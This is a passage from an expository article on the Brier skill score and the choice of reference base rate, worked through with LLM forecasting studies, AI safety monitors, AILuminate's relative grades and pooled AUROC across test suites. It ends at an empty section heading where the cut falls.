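In September 2026 Li, Li and Cong, in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, published a test that avoids some of these problems. They took 3,000 resolved questions from another prediction market, Polymarket, and asked six models for a probability and nothing else. The models saw only the question, with no web search. Half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025, and Li and colleagues computed a separate base rate for each half. For the later half, they found:

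| Model | Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Difference | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 | −0.08 |

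Li and colleagues report the plain difference, and the last column divides that difference by the base rate's score. All four Claude models beat the base rate by more than sampling error would explain, Qwen 32B matched it, and Qwen 7B did worse. The 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5's Brier score is 0.176 to 0.196, which corresponds to a skill score of about 0.09 to 0.19.

The later study bases each score on roughly four to five times as many questions as KalshiBench and gives intervals. It also compares models directly by averaging the difference in their squared errors over the questions that both answered. On that measure, Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. The higher skill scores don't show that models improved between the two studies. The questions came from different markets and may have differed in predictability, and the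 newest of the six models dates from December 2025.

The scores may also be too high for some models. The later half begins in mid-2025, and 488 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 questions in that half had resolved before the model's training cutoff of January 2026. Its training data may have included some of the answers. If so, the effect on its score was small, since it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

The study also gives a real example of a Brier score that improved because the base rate changed. For Claude Opus, the score fell from 0.207 on the earlier questions to 0.193 on the later ones, as if the model were better at predicting events that happened after its training. The uncertainty term fell more, from 0.233 to 0.215. Resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, and the reliability term fell from 0.023 to 0.012. The skill scores are 0.11 and 0.10, so the model did about equally well on both halves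 relative to the base rate.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the topic of a question matters far more than the choice among the Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather questions and 0.229 on geopolitics. But these are raw Brier scores, published without each topic's base rate, so part of the gap may reflect only how often the answer was "no". The geopolitics score also comes from 34 questions, a small sample.

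### Hedging against a sample base rate

Both studies took the base rate from the questions they were scoring. In a second paper from 1973, Murphy showed that this makes the skill score improper, meaning forecasters can raise their expected score by giving forecasts they don't believe.

The reason is that the skill score divides every squared error by x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the share of cases in which the event happened. This amounts to multiplying each error by a weight w = 1/[x̄(1 − x̄)]. For a case with outcome x (1 or 0), the forecast p that minimises the expected value of w(p − x)² is

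p = E[wx] / E[w]

where E means the expected value according to the forecaster's beliefs. If w were a fixed number it would cancel, leaving p = E[x], which is the forecaster's true belief. But x̄ includes the outcome of the case being forecast, so w depends on x. When events are less common than non-events, one more event usually brings x̄ closer to a half and lowers the weight. Errors therefore cost less when the event happens, and it pays to understate its probability.

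Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts and believes each event has an independent 30% chance. The skill score is undefined when all the outcomes are the same, so this example excludes those samples. The forecaster maximizes the expected score by saying 27% every time, which raises it by about 0.006 over saying 30%. With 100 forecasts, the best forecast is 29.6%, and the gain is less than 0.0001. Murphy similarly found that the incentive to hedge is usually modest and shrinks with sample size, and concluded that the score is approximately proper from about 100 forecasts. He also examined a version that computes a separate skill score for each forecast, which can encourage much more hedging.

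A test with 100 cases gives less protection against hedging when the base rate is 2%. A forecaster who believes each event has a 2% chance would get the best expected skill score by forecasting 1.7%, and about 13% of such samples contain no events. With 300 or more questions and a base rate well above zero, as in the two studies above, hedging would gain almost nothing. The problem is more serious for a small safety test of a rare behaviour, particularly if a developer tunes a monitor to maximise its skill score.

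Even specialists have disagreed about whether the Brier skill score is proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson's 2004 slides, *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, listed it as strictly proper, and a journal article by Mason made a similar claim the same year. Gneiting and Raftery rejected Mason's argument because it rested on unjustified approximations. Jolliffe and Stephenson had corrected their position by 2008, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*.

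They also gave the remedy, which is to take the reference rate from data other than the cases being scored. The reference's Brier score then doesn't depend on those cases' outcomes, so the weight is a constant and the skill score is proper at any sample size. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) does this by taking climatology from the training period and scoring forecasts on later data. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, instead estimates the rate from the evaluation set, but it averages over a grid of locations and many dates, so the incentive to hedge is probably negligible. However, an independent rate that no longer fits the test can make an uninformative forecaster look skilled.

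### A zero that depends on the reference

Even with an independent base rate, different uninformative forecasts get different skill scores. On suite B, a constant 0.02 gets zero, a constant 0.05 gets −0.046 and a constant 0.5 gets −11.8, though each assigns the same probability to harmful and harmless responses. An equitable score would give all three the same expected value. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, for a large class of scores, no proper score is equitable.

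Their proof covers additive scores, which are averages of a separate penalty for each forecast. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for forecasting p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

(1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p)

For the score to be proper, this must be lowest at p = q, whatever q is. Its derivative with respect to p must be zero there, so

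S₀′(p)/S₁′(p) = −p/(1 − p)

Now let θ be the base rate. A forecaster who always says p gets an average penalty, in the long run, of (1 − θ)S₀(p) + θS₁(p). For the score to be equitable, this must be the same for every p. Its derivative must then be zero everywhere, so

S₀′(p)/S₁′(p) = −θ/(1 − θ)

The first ratio changes with the forecast, while the base rate fixes the second, so only a score that ignores the forecast can satisfy both. The Brier score has S₀ = p² and S₁ = (1 − p)², which gives the first ratio. The absolute difference has S₀ = p and S₁ = 1 − p, which gives a ratio of −1. It is therefore equitable when the base rate is one half, but it is never proper, because a forecaster does best by exaggerating to 0 or 1.

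The theorem doesn't strictly cover a skill score whose reference forecast is computed from the same sample, because each forecast's contribution then depends on the other outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the conflict extends to these scores but did not prove it.

Whether a forecaster "has skill" depends on the reference forecast. The overconfident monitor on suite A has a Brier score of 0.25. Its skill score is −0.04 against the base rate, but 0.25 against random probabilities between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of one third. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast. For the Brier score, that is a constant forecast of the base rate, so a forecaster who truly beats it also beats every forecast that ignores the content of the cases. The base rate is therefore a better reference than random guessing or a constant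 50% forecast, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. They also consider propriety more important than equitability, which they argue matters mainly for yes-or-no forecasts like Finley's.

Sampling noise lowers the skill scores of monitors that produce a probability by sampling. Suppose a developer asks an AI judge ten times whether a response is harmful and uses the share of "yes" answers as the probability. If the judge guesses at random but says "yes" at exactly the base rate, p, its forecasts still vary from one response to the next. This variation adds p(1 − p)/10 to the expected Brier score, so the expected skill score is −0.1, whatever the base rate. With 100 samples, it would be −0.01. Sampling noise could also bring the score of a judge with some real ability down to near zero.

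Weather forecasters face this problem with ensembles, where the forecast probability is the share of simulations in which the event occurs. One response has been to replace the constant base-rate forecast with a random ensemble of the same size as the reference, which is easier to beat. The random ensemble suits comparisons between judges sampled different numbers of times, but the constant base rate is the fairer test of whether a judge's output is worth using as it stands.

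### Small samples

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that the ratio is also biased in small samples. His simplest example uses forecasts of a quantity instead of an event. Two systems each forecast the true value plus random noise of the same size, so neither is better. But if one serves as the reference and N is the number of forecasts, the expected skill score of the other is

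1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

The average skill score is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with 100. Swapping the two systems gives the same negative value, so whichever one serves as the reference looks better on average. This happens because the skill score divides by the reference's error. In some samples that error is unusually low by chance, which makes the score very negative, and the samples where the reference does badly don't offset this.

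Wheatcroft found the same kind of bias in simulations with the Brier score. Each event had two forecasts, both random probabilities, and a coin flip decided which was the event's true probability. In small samples, the average skill score was below zero, while the average difference between the two Brier scores was not noticeably biased. He warns that a significance test based on the skill score would too often show the reference to be superior.

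Comparing a forecaster with the sample's own base rate creates a similar bias against the forecaster, because nobody could have known that rate in advance. Suppose a forecaster always states the true long-run rate. The observed rate in any sample will differ slightly, and forecasting that observed rate for every case gives the best Brier score of any constant forecast. The forecaster's expected skill score is therefore about −1/n, where n is the number of cases. That is −0.02 for 50 cases but only −0.003 for 300, which is far too small to matter for KalshiBench.

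Random error is usually a bigger problem than bias. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found that establishing skill at forecasting infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts. Even 300 responses from a suite with a 2% base rate would contain only about six harmful ones, and one or two of them could decide the result. The paper gives formulas for the sampling error that need only simple summaries of the forecasts and outcomes, so an evaluator can easily report a confidence interval with every skill score.

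### A perfect score that nobody can reach

A skill score of 0.15 means that a forecaster has achieved 15% of the improvement over the base-rate forecast that perfect knowledge of the outcomes would allow. Wheatcroft objects that such knowledge is usually impossible, so 15% is not the share of the achievable improvement. A weather forecaster with a perfect model would still have imperfect measurements of today's atmosphere, so the best possible forecast would be a set of probabilities. The denominator should use that forecast's score, but nobody knows what it is.

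In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scored a model that stated each true risk exactly. Its median Brier score was 0.167. The base rate is 50%, which gives a reference score of 0.25, so even the best possible forecaster gets a skill score of only one third. When the true risks clustered more closely around 50%, the best possible Brier score was 0.20 and the skill score 0.20.

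The two populations have the same base rate and both forecasters are perfect, yet one forecaster has a much higher skill score. A score of 0.15 on one test could therefore be close to the highest achievable, while 0.30 on another leaves a lot of room for improvement. Hoessly also warns against calling a model useless because its Brier score is close to that of the base-rate forecast. If every response on suite B had a 2% chance of being harmful given what the monitor can see, a constant forecast of 0.02 would be the best possible.

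Wheatcroft also objects that skill scores based on different measures share a scale but aren't comparable. On suite A, the calibrated monitor's forecasts have a Brier skill score of 0.167 but a logarithmic skill score of 0.13. Neither number measures how useful the monitor is, because that depends on the consequences of missing a harmful response and of flagging a harmless one.

### Reporting the difference instead

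Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between two scores:

improvement = reference Brier score − Brier score

The difference between the reference forecast's Brier score and the forecaster's involves no division, so it avoids the small-sample bias if the evaluator fixes the reference forecast in advance. It is also proper, because honest forecasts minimise the expected Brier score and the forecaster can't influence the reference score. It remains proper even if the reference rate comes from the same sample, although the comparison is then slightly unfair to the forecaster. The average disadvantage is p(1 − p)/n, which would be 0.0008 for KalshiBench.

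*Foresight Arena* uses this form, with the market price on each question as the reference. It calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 resolved predictions, and that an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. Li and colleagues' paired comparisons also use this form, with one model as the reference for the other. Paired comparisons don't require a definition of an unskilled forecast, which is one reason Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend comparing forecasting systems in pairs.

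But the difference between a monitor's score and the base-rate forecast's score can replace the ratio only when all monitors answer the same questions. The calibrated monitor on suite A improves on the base-rate forecast by 0.04, while even a perfect monitor on suite B could improve on it by only 0.0196. Comparing results from different suites still requires the ratio, along with each suite's base rate and a confidence interval. If the suites also differ in how predictable their events are, a gap between two skill scores may be weak evidence of which monitor is better.

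## Choosing the reference rate

A skill score of zero means only that a forecaster did as well as the reference, so the choice of reference decides what the score measures. An AI evaluator has five main candidates:

| Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The rate in the test sample | Did the forecaster add anything to knowing how often the event happened in this test? |
| A rate from earlier, independent data | Did it beat someone who had only past records? |
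| Random guessing | Does it know anything at all? |
| The previous model | Is the new version better than the one it replaces? |
| A fixed panel of other models | How does the system compare with its competitors? |

The sample rate is the hardest constant forecast to beat, though using it as the reference makes the skill score slightly improper. Random guessing is usually the easiest reference to beat.

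Using the previous model's rate as the reference is like a persistence forecast in meteorology, which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. This reference suits a developer deciding whether to release an update, but not comparisons between developers. If one developer cuts its model's harmful-response rate from 8% to 4% and another cuts its rate from 1% to 0.8%, their skill scores are 0.5 and 0.2, even though the second model gives harmful responses a fifth as often.

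### A past rate and the rate in the test

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion instead of stopping early. The completion rate was 75.4%. A constant forecast of 0.754 would have a Brier score of 0.754 × 0.246 = 0.185, but the study's base-rate forecast scored 0.193.

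The gap arises because Fezzi took the base rate from older trials. Of 1,691 trials that started by 2015, 84.2% ran to completion, and all the test trials started later. If a forecaster always states c and the test's base rate is p, the Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second part is the reliability term in Murphy's identity. Its value here is (0.842 − 0.754)² = 0.008, which raises the reference score from 0.185 to 0.193.

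An older rate keeps the skill score proper but is slightly easier to beat. These are the skill scores that the published Brier scores imply against three references:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Against 84.2% | Against 75.4% | Against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
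| Statistical model trained on the older trials | 0.159 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.11 |

The ranking is the same in every column because each column divides all the Brier scores by the same number. Only the position of zero changes. DeepSeek, which answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, scores better than a constant 50% but worse than both base rates.

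Fezzi doesn't explain why the completion rate fell. One likely contributor is that the sample includes only trials that have ended and posted results, so among recent trials it would include many that stopped early and miss long ones still running. In that case, 84.2% was never the right rate for the test trials. Someone who forecast 75% for every trial would get a skill score of 0.04 against that rate without distinguishing between trials.

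The models also had information that the reference lacked. The older rate uses no trial that started after 2015, whereas nearly all the test trials had finished before the training cutoffs of Claude and GPT-5.5. Claude returned the exact registry number for 69% of the test trials when given only their designs. The prompts also included the number of patients enrolled, which the registry updates after a trial stops.

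Fezzi therefore ran a second test without enrolment figures, on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff. It measured how often a model gave a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one, where 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. Claude scored 0.72, compared with 0.90 on the main test, also without enrolment figures. The later trials may have been harder to predict, but Claude's skill score of 0.48 probably overstates how well it would forecast a new trial, and choosing a different base rate would not correct that.

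### When the model's own accuracy is the reference

Two weather forecasters who cover the same city on the same days have the same base rate of rain, so their skill scores have the same reference. But when language models state their confidence in their own answers, each model's base rate is its own accuracy, so their skill scores can have different references even if they answer the same questions.

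Suppose model A gets 60% of the answers right and its stated confidence has a Brier score of 0.18. Model B gets 95% right and has a Brier score of 0.045. If each model always stated its own accuracy, A would score 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and B would score 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The skill scores are therefore

A: 1 − 0.18/0.24 = 0.25

B: 1 − 0.045/0.0475 ≈ 0.05

B's raw score is four times better, but A's skill score is about five times higher. Two calibrated models could produce these numbers as follows:

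| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the surer half of its answers | 84.5% | 100% |
| Confidence on the other half | 35.5% | 90% |

The raw score suits someone who wants to know how far each stated confidence will be from the outcome. Most of B's advantage on this score comes from its high accuracy, because always stating 95% would have scored nearly as well. The skill score suits someone who wants to know how much information the stated confidences add beyond the model's overall accuracy, such as a researcher studying whether training improves self-assessment.

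For a user deciding which model to use, B is the obvious choice, because even the less certain half of its answers is right more often than the more certain half of A's. B's confidence is also more useful than its skill score of 0.05 suggests. All of its errors are among the answers it gave with 90% confidence, so a user who checked only those would catch every error. The skill score is low because nine in ten of those answers are right, and the right and wrong ones have the same stated confidence.

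The raw score is flawed too, because a model that is right 5% of the time and always states 5% confidence also scores 0.0475, almost the same as B.

Giving both models the same reference doesn't automatically settle the matter:

| Reference | Skill of A | Skill of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own accuracy | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Always 50% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Always 77.5%, the average accuracy | 0.33 | 0.42 |
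| Always 95% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A constant 50% scores 0.25 on both models' answers, so it always preserves the raw order. Any other constant can score differently on each model's answers, because the models are right at different rates. A constant 95% scores 0.0475 on B's answers and 0.36 on A's. In the last row, A gets credit for beating a reference that far overstated how often A is right.

A cleaner solution is to have every model give the probability that each statement on a fixed list is true. The base rate is then the same for every model, and knowing more raises a model's skill score. The prediction-market studies work this way. When each model writes its own free-form answers, evaluators can report accuracy, the Brier score and the skill score together.

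### Grades relative to other systems

When a test records only whether each response was harmful, the reference can be another system's failure rate. AILuminate, a safety test from the nonprofit MLCommons, uses this kind of reference. The official test gives a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of AI evaluators then judges whether each response violates the test's standard.

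Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how the percentage of violating responses becomes a grade. For every grade except the top one, they divide it by the reference system's percentage. A perfect system would have no violations, so 1 minus this ratio is a skill score:

| Grade | Violating responses | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | Not used |
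| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | 0.5 or more |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | From just above −2 to −0.5 |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | −2 or less |

The reference comes from the two "accessible" systems that do best on the test. Accessible systems are small (fewer than 15 billion parameters) and have relatively open weights, so outsiders can download and run them. The reference score is the worse of the two systems' scores, both overall and for each hazard, which guarantees that at least two accessible systems are rated Good or better.

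Readers can't tell the underlying rate from a grade, and that rate can be high. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* is a draft test of resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its grade boundaries are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system could give violating responses to more than one in five prompts on this test and still be graded Good.

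MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems tested in English. None was graded Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model, was Very Good in English but only Good in MLCommons' French results, while Mistral Large with output moderation got a higher grade in French than in English. We can't tell from the grades alone whether these two systems or the reference behaved differently in French.

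The version numbers are confusing. The French edition came out as v1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), but in June 2026 MLCommons still labelled the safety benchmark v1.0, with Chinese and Hindi versions in development.

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard. If a chatbot and the reference both give violating responses 4% of the time, the chatbot is graded Good. If the reference later falls to 1%, the unchanged chatbot becomes Poor. Even if its developer halves its rate to 2%, its grade drops to Fair. The grade compares a chatbot with current systems, which is what a buyer choosing between chatbots needs, but someone estimating harm needs the percentage itself. Official scores are also tied to a particular benchmark release, which further complicates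 comparing grades from different years.

A reference built from small open models can also become outdated. If the largest systems improve and the small ones don't, most of the leading systems will be graded Very Good, and the grade will no longer distinguish between them.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the grade Good a "competitive" level of safety given the present state of the art in one passage and the "minimum acceptable level" in another. A grade set relative to other systems can support the first description but not the second, because all the systems on the market could be unacceptably unsafe. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, and that threshold is an aspiration, not an estimate of tolerable risk.

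### References close to zero

Fezzi's study shows what a shrinking reference score does to the skill of a single set of forecasts. A cancer trial can stop because the drug doesn't work, but also because it runs out of money or patients. Fezzi therefore rescored the forecasts after removing the trials that stopped for reasons such as recruitment or funding, and again after keeping only the stops that explicitly cited efficacy or futility:

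| Stopped trials included | Completion rate | Reference Brier score | Claude's Brier score | Claude's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.4% | 0.193 | 0.101 | 0.48 |
| Without recruitment, funding and similar stops | 88.1% | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.07 |
| Efficacy or futility only | 94.1% | 0.057 | 0.089 | −0.56 |

Claude separated completed from stopped trials about equally well in all three versions. All three contain the same 509 completed trials, so Claude's errors on those trials stay in the score, while the reference improves with each stopped trial removed. Claude's mean forecast was too low even in the first version, and this lowers the skill score more as completion becomes more common.

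Recalibrating Claude's forecasts raises the last skill score from −0.56 to 0.28. Fezzi reports that all four models beat the constant in this version once recalibrated, but DeepSeek only narrowly, scoring 0.055 against 0.057. The recalibration used other trials from the test, so it could adjust the forecasts to the test's completion rate, while the reference was still based on the older rate. A constant forecast of 94.1% would score 0.0555, effectively the same as DeepSeek.

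AILuminate would have a similar problem if its reference became very safe. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, one violating response is a rate of 0.1%. If the reference gave two violating responses for some hazard, a system that gave one would be graded Excellent, two Good, three Fair and six Poor. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The evaluators' mistakes would also matter more. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the evaluators to miss few violations, at the expense of more false alarms, and argue that comparing with a reference largely offsets the error because the reference has the same bias. The comparison offsets less of the error when rates are low. Suppose the evaluators wrongly flag 1% of safe responses. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of about 1.1%, and a reference with a true rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of about 1.5%. The true ratio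 is 0.2, which is Very Good, but the measured ratio is 0.73, which is Good. Subtracting the two rates instead would remove nearly all of the shared error. Even a system with no violations would have a measured rate of 1%, which is too high for Excellent.

A reference of exactly zero makes the ratio undefined. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran into this while training models that control robots. Their method, FailBank, retrains a control model on corrections from a safety system, and the reference is the model before retraining. They combine its failure rate with a cost for unwanted contact with protected objects:

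score = exp[−½ × (failure rate / original failure rate + cost / original cost)]

The original model always scores about 0.368, and a model with no failures and no cost scores 1.

On a hard task with an onion, retraining cut the model's cost from 0.067 to 0.004 and raised its success rate from 81.3% to 82.7%, for a score of 0.608. On a hard task with a tomato, retraining cut the cost from 53.07 to 38.55 and raised the success rate from 74.0% to 84.9%, but the score was only 0.520. The onion task scored higher mainly because retraining removed nearly all of a cost that was already tiny.

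The uncertainty is also a problem. Cui and colleagues estimated it by resampling the test runs 2,000 times. For the onion task, the original cost was above zero in only 1,273 of those samples, and the score was undefined in the rest. On an easier task with an apple, where the original cost was 0.12, the 95% interval for the retrained model ran from 0.004 to 0.535, which includes both a severe decline and a clear improvement.

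With a second control model, the original cost was zero on four of the ten tasks. On one of them, retraining raised the success rate from 56% to 84% and the cost from 0 to 0.06, which most people would call an improvement. Scoring it would mean dividing by zero, so Cui and colleagues left a dash. They could have added a small number to both costs, but the result would have depended on the number. Adding 0.01 gives a score of 0.03, far below the original model's 0.368, while adding 1 gives 0.49.

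They also averaged the failure rates and costs over all ten tasks before dividing, which avoids a zero denominator. On the first control model, FailBank scored 0.498 this way, against 0.350 for a safety system that overrides the robot while it works. But the highest-cost tasks dominate these averages. One task involving a lemon accounts for a third of the original model's total cost, and neither method ever completed it.

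Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the formula after seeing the first model's results on eight of the ten tasks. FailBank also beat the overriding safety system on the two tasks they ran afterwards. Choosing the reference rate and the rule for small denominators before testing would have removed the doubt about the other eight.

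## Combining tests whose failure rates differ

In the robot study, averaging ten tasks before dividing let the highest-cost tasks dominate. Pooling tests with different base rates can even give a good skill score to a forecaster who has no skill on any of the tests.

### Two islands that nobody can forecast

*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrates this with an imaginary planet with two islands. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on island 1 and −α on island 2. Each forecast is made by taking 100 more random draws from the same island's distribution and using the share above zero as the probability that the temperature will exceed zero. These forecasts contain no information about any particular day, so their skill should be zero.

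Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and scored the two islands together, using their pooled base rate as the reference. The skill score rose as the islands' climates grew apart, and the forecasts looked nearly perfect when α was very large. This happened because the pooled base rate is always 50%, and a forecaster who knows that island 1 is warm and island 2 is cold easily beats a constant forecast of 50%.

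Test suites can behave like the islands. Suppose that two suites have the same number of responses, with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for harmful ones. A monitor outputs 0.9 for everything in the first suite and 0.1 for everything in the second. Its Brier score within each suite is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The base-rate forecast has the same score, so the monitor's skill is zero in both suites. In the pooled data the base rate is 0.5 and the reference scores 0.25:

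pooled skill = 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64

This effect grows with the gap between the suites' base rates. If the base rates are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, a monitor that uses only the base rates gets a pooled skill score of 4d². For base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, that score is only 0.04.

Pooling also makes good monitors harder to distinguish from bad ones. A monitor that halved the Brier score within both suites would have a skill score of 0.5 in each, but its pooled score would rise only from 0.64 to 0.82.

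The effect can be large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts by their hits beyond those expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they put the whole country in one table, but about 0.28 when they split it into six groups of areas with similar rain frequencies and averaged the groups' scores.

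One objection is that pooling only redefines the climatology, and that the pooled score is correct relative to the new one. In slides with the same title, Hamill and Juras reply that people can calculate the score this way but shouldn't, because they will mistake differences in climate for skill.

The objection is stronger for some AI monitors. Suppose one suite consists of malware requests and the other of cooking questions, and the monitor will see both in use without labels. Recognising a malware request is then part of the monitor's job, and the pooled score measures something useful if the mix of suites resembles real traffic. But if the base rates differ only because the designers of one suite picked harder prompts, the pooled score mostly reflects that choice.

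### Two repairs that disagree

Hamill and Juras propose two ways to get a single number without this problem. Both use a separate base rate for each suite. The first averages the Brier scores and the reference Brier scores over all the items, then divides:

skill = 1 − average Brier score / average reference Brier score

The second method computes a skill score for each suite and averages the results, weighting each suite by its number of items. Both methods give zero for the two islands, apart from sampling error.

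They can disagree when a monitor does better on one suite than on another. Suppose that a monitor makes the calibrated forecasts on suite A, with a Brier score of 0.20 against a reference of 0.24, and always outputs 0.05 on suite B, where it scores 0.0205 against 0.0196. With equal numbers of items, the results are:

| Method | Calculation | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with one base rate of 0.21 | 1 − 0.110/0.166 | 0.34 |
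| Reference computed within each suite | 1 − (0.20 + 0.0205)/(0.24 + 0.0196) | 0.15 |
| Average of the two skill scores | (0.167 − 0.046)/2 | 0.06 |

The pooled score is twice the monitor's skill on its better suite.

Computing the reference within each suite gives more weight to suites with base rates near a half. The overall score is an average of the suites' skill scores, weighted by the number of items times the uncertainty term. Suite A gets 92% of the weight and suite B gets 8%, although both have the same number of items. A monitor that is useless on every suite of rare harms could therefore get nearly the same overall score as one that is useful on them.

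A second island experiment shows the same uneven weighting. The event was now a temperature above 2. Forecasts were again random on island 1, but on island 2 they had a correlation of 0.9 with the observed temperatures. Hamill and Juras then widened the spread of temperatures on island 2, which raised the frequency of the event there from 3% to 26%. Island 2's equitable threat score rose from 0.42 to 0.53, but the score for both islands combined rose from 0.19 to 0.50, because island 2 now supplied more than 98% of the hits. Hamill and Juras note that, for the Brier skill score, only averaging the separate skill scores removes this imbalance.

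Averaging the skill scores counts every item equally, but the result is very sensitive to small errors on suites of rare events. If the monitor always output 0.5 on suite B, the average would be −5.8, compared with −0.73 under the other method. Hamill and Juras warn about such outliers, and about subsets too small to give good estimates of their base rates.

Statisticians know this as the choice between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. It was discussed at length as early as 1934, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014). The ratio of averages suits someone who cares about total squared error over all the items. The average of ratios is better for checking that a monitor works on every kind of harm, as long as each suite has enough events. With only a few suites, publishing every suite's skill score is safer.

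Hamill and Juras also suggest choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above each island's own median. This rarely suits safety tests, because "worse than the median response in this suite" is not a useful definition of harm. They also recommend checking, before using any metric, that a base-rate forecast scores zero as expected. An evaluator can easily do this by running the scoring code on a dummy monitor that outputs each suite's base rate. If the dummy monitor scores 0.64 instead of zero, the code is pooling the suites.

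### The same problem in ranking measures

Many studies of monitors report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Within one suite, AUROC doesn't depend on the share of harmful items, but pooling suites with different shares can inflate it. The monitor that scores each response using only its suite's base rate, 0.9 or 0.1, gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

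*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the reason, in a study of signals that predict whether a language model's attempt at a question will succeed:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both items come from the same group. In the two-suite example, 18% of the pairs come from the same suite. The monitor gives both items in these pairs the same score, and a tie counts as half, so they contribute 0.09. In another 81% of pairs, the harmful response comes from the first suite and the harmless one from the second, and the monitor ranks them correctly. It ranks the remaining 1% wrongly.

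The paper treats each question as a group, so a predictor that uses only the question always has a within-group AUROC of exactly 0.5. It also describes a problem with estimating the group's success rate for each attempt from the other attempts. Leaving out a success gives a lower estimate than leaving out a failure, so every failed attempt gets a higher predicted success rate than every successful one in the same group. The within-group AUROC is then zero, which looks like a strong relationship in the wrong direction.

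Honesty tests can have this problem when they combine different instructions. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), one score for detecting a Qwen model's deceptive answers had an AUROC of 0.732 on one dataset when prompts that asked for false content were excluded, and 0.793 when they were included. The paper warns that the higher figure partly measures which prompt produced the response.

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated each patient's risk of a condition from earlier hospital notes. They then paired each scan that showed the condition with one that didn't, from a patient at nearly the same estimated risk. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC of an image model fell from 0.879 to 0.722. Some of this drop may have occurred because scans of high-risk patients without the condition are harder to read, rather than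 because the original score overstated the model's skill. Matching items this closely may therefore change the difficulty of a test as well as remove the effect of base rates.

Averaging AUROCs over groups also requires choosing weights. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) uses the unweighted mean over the four parts of a test instead of the pooled figure. The smallest part therefore gets 25% of the weight, although it has only 7% of the questions (250 of 3,730).

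### Re-weighting to a common mix

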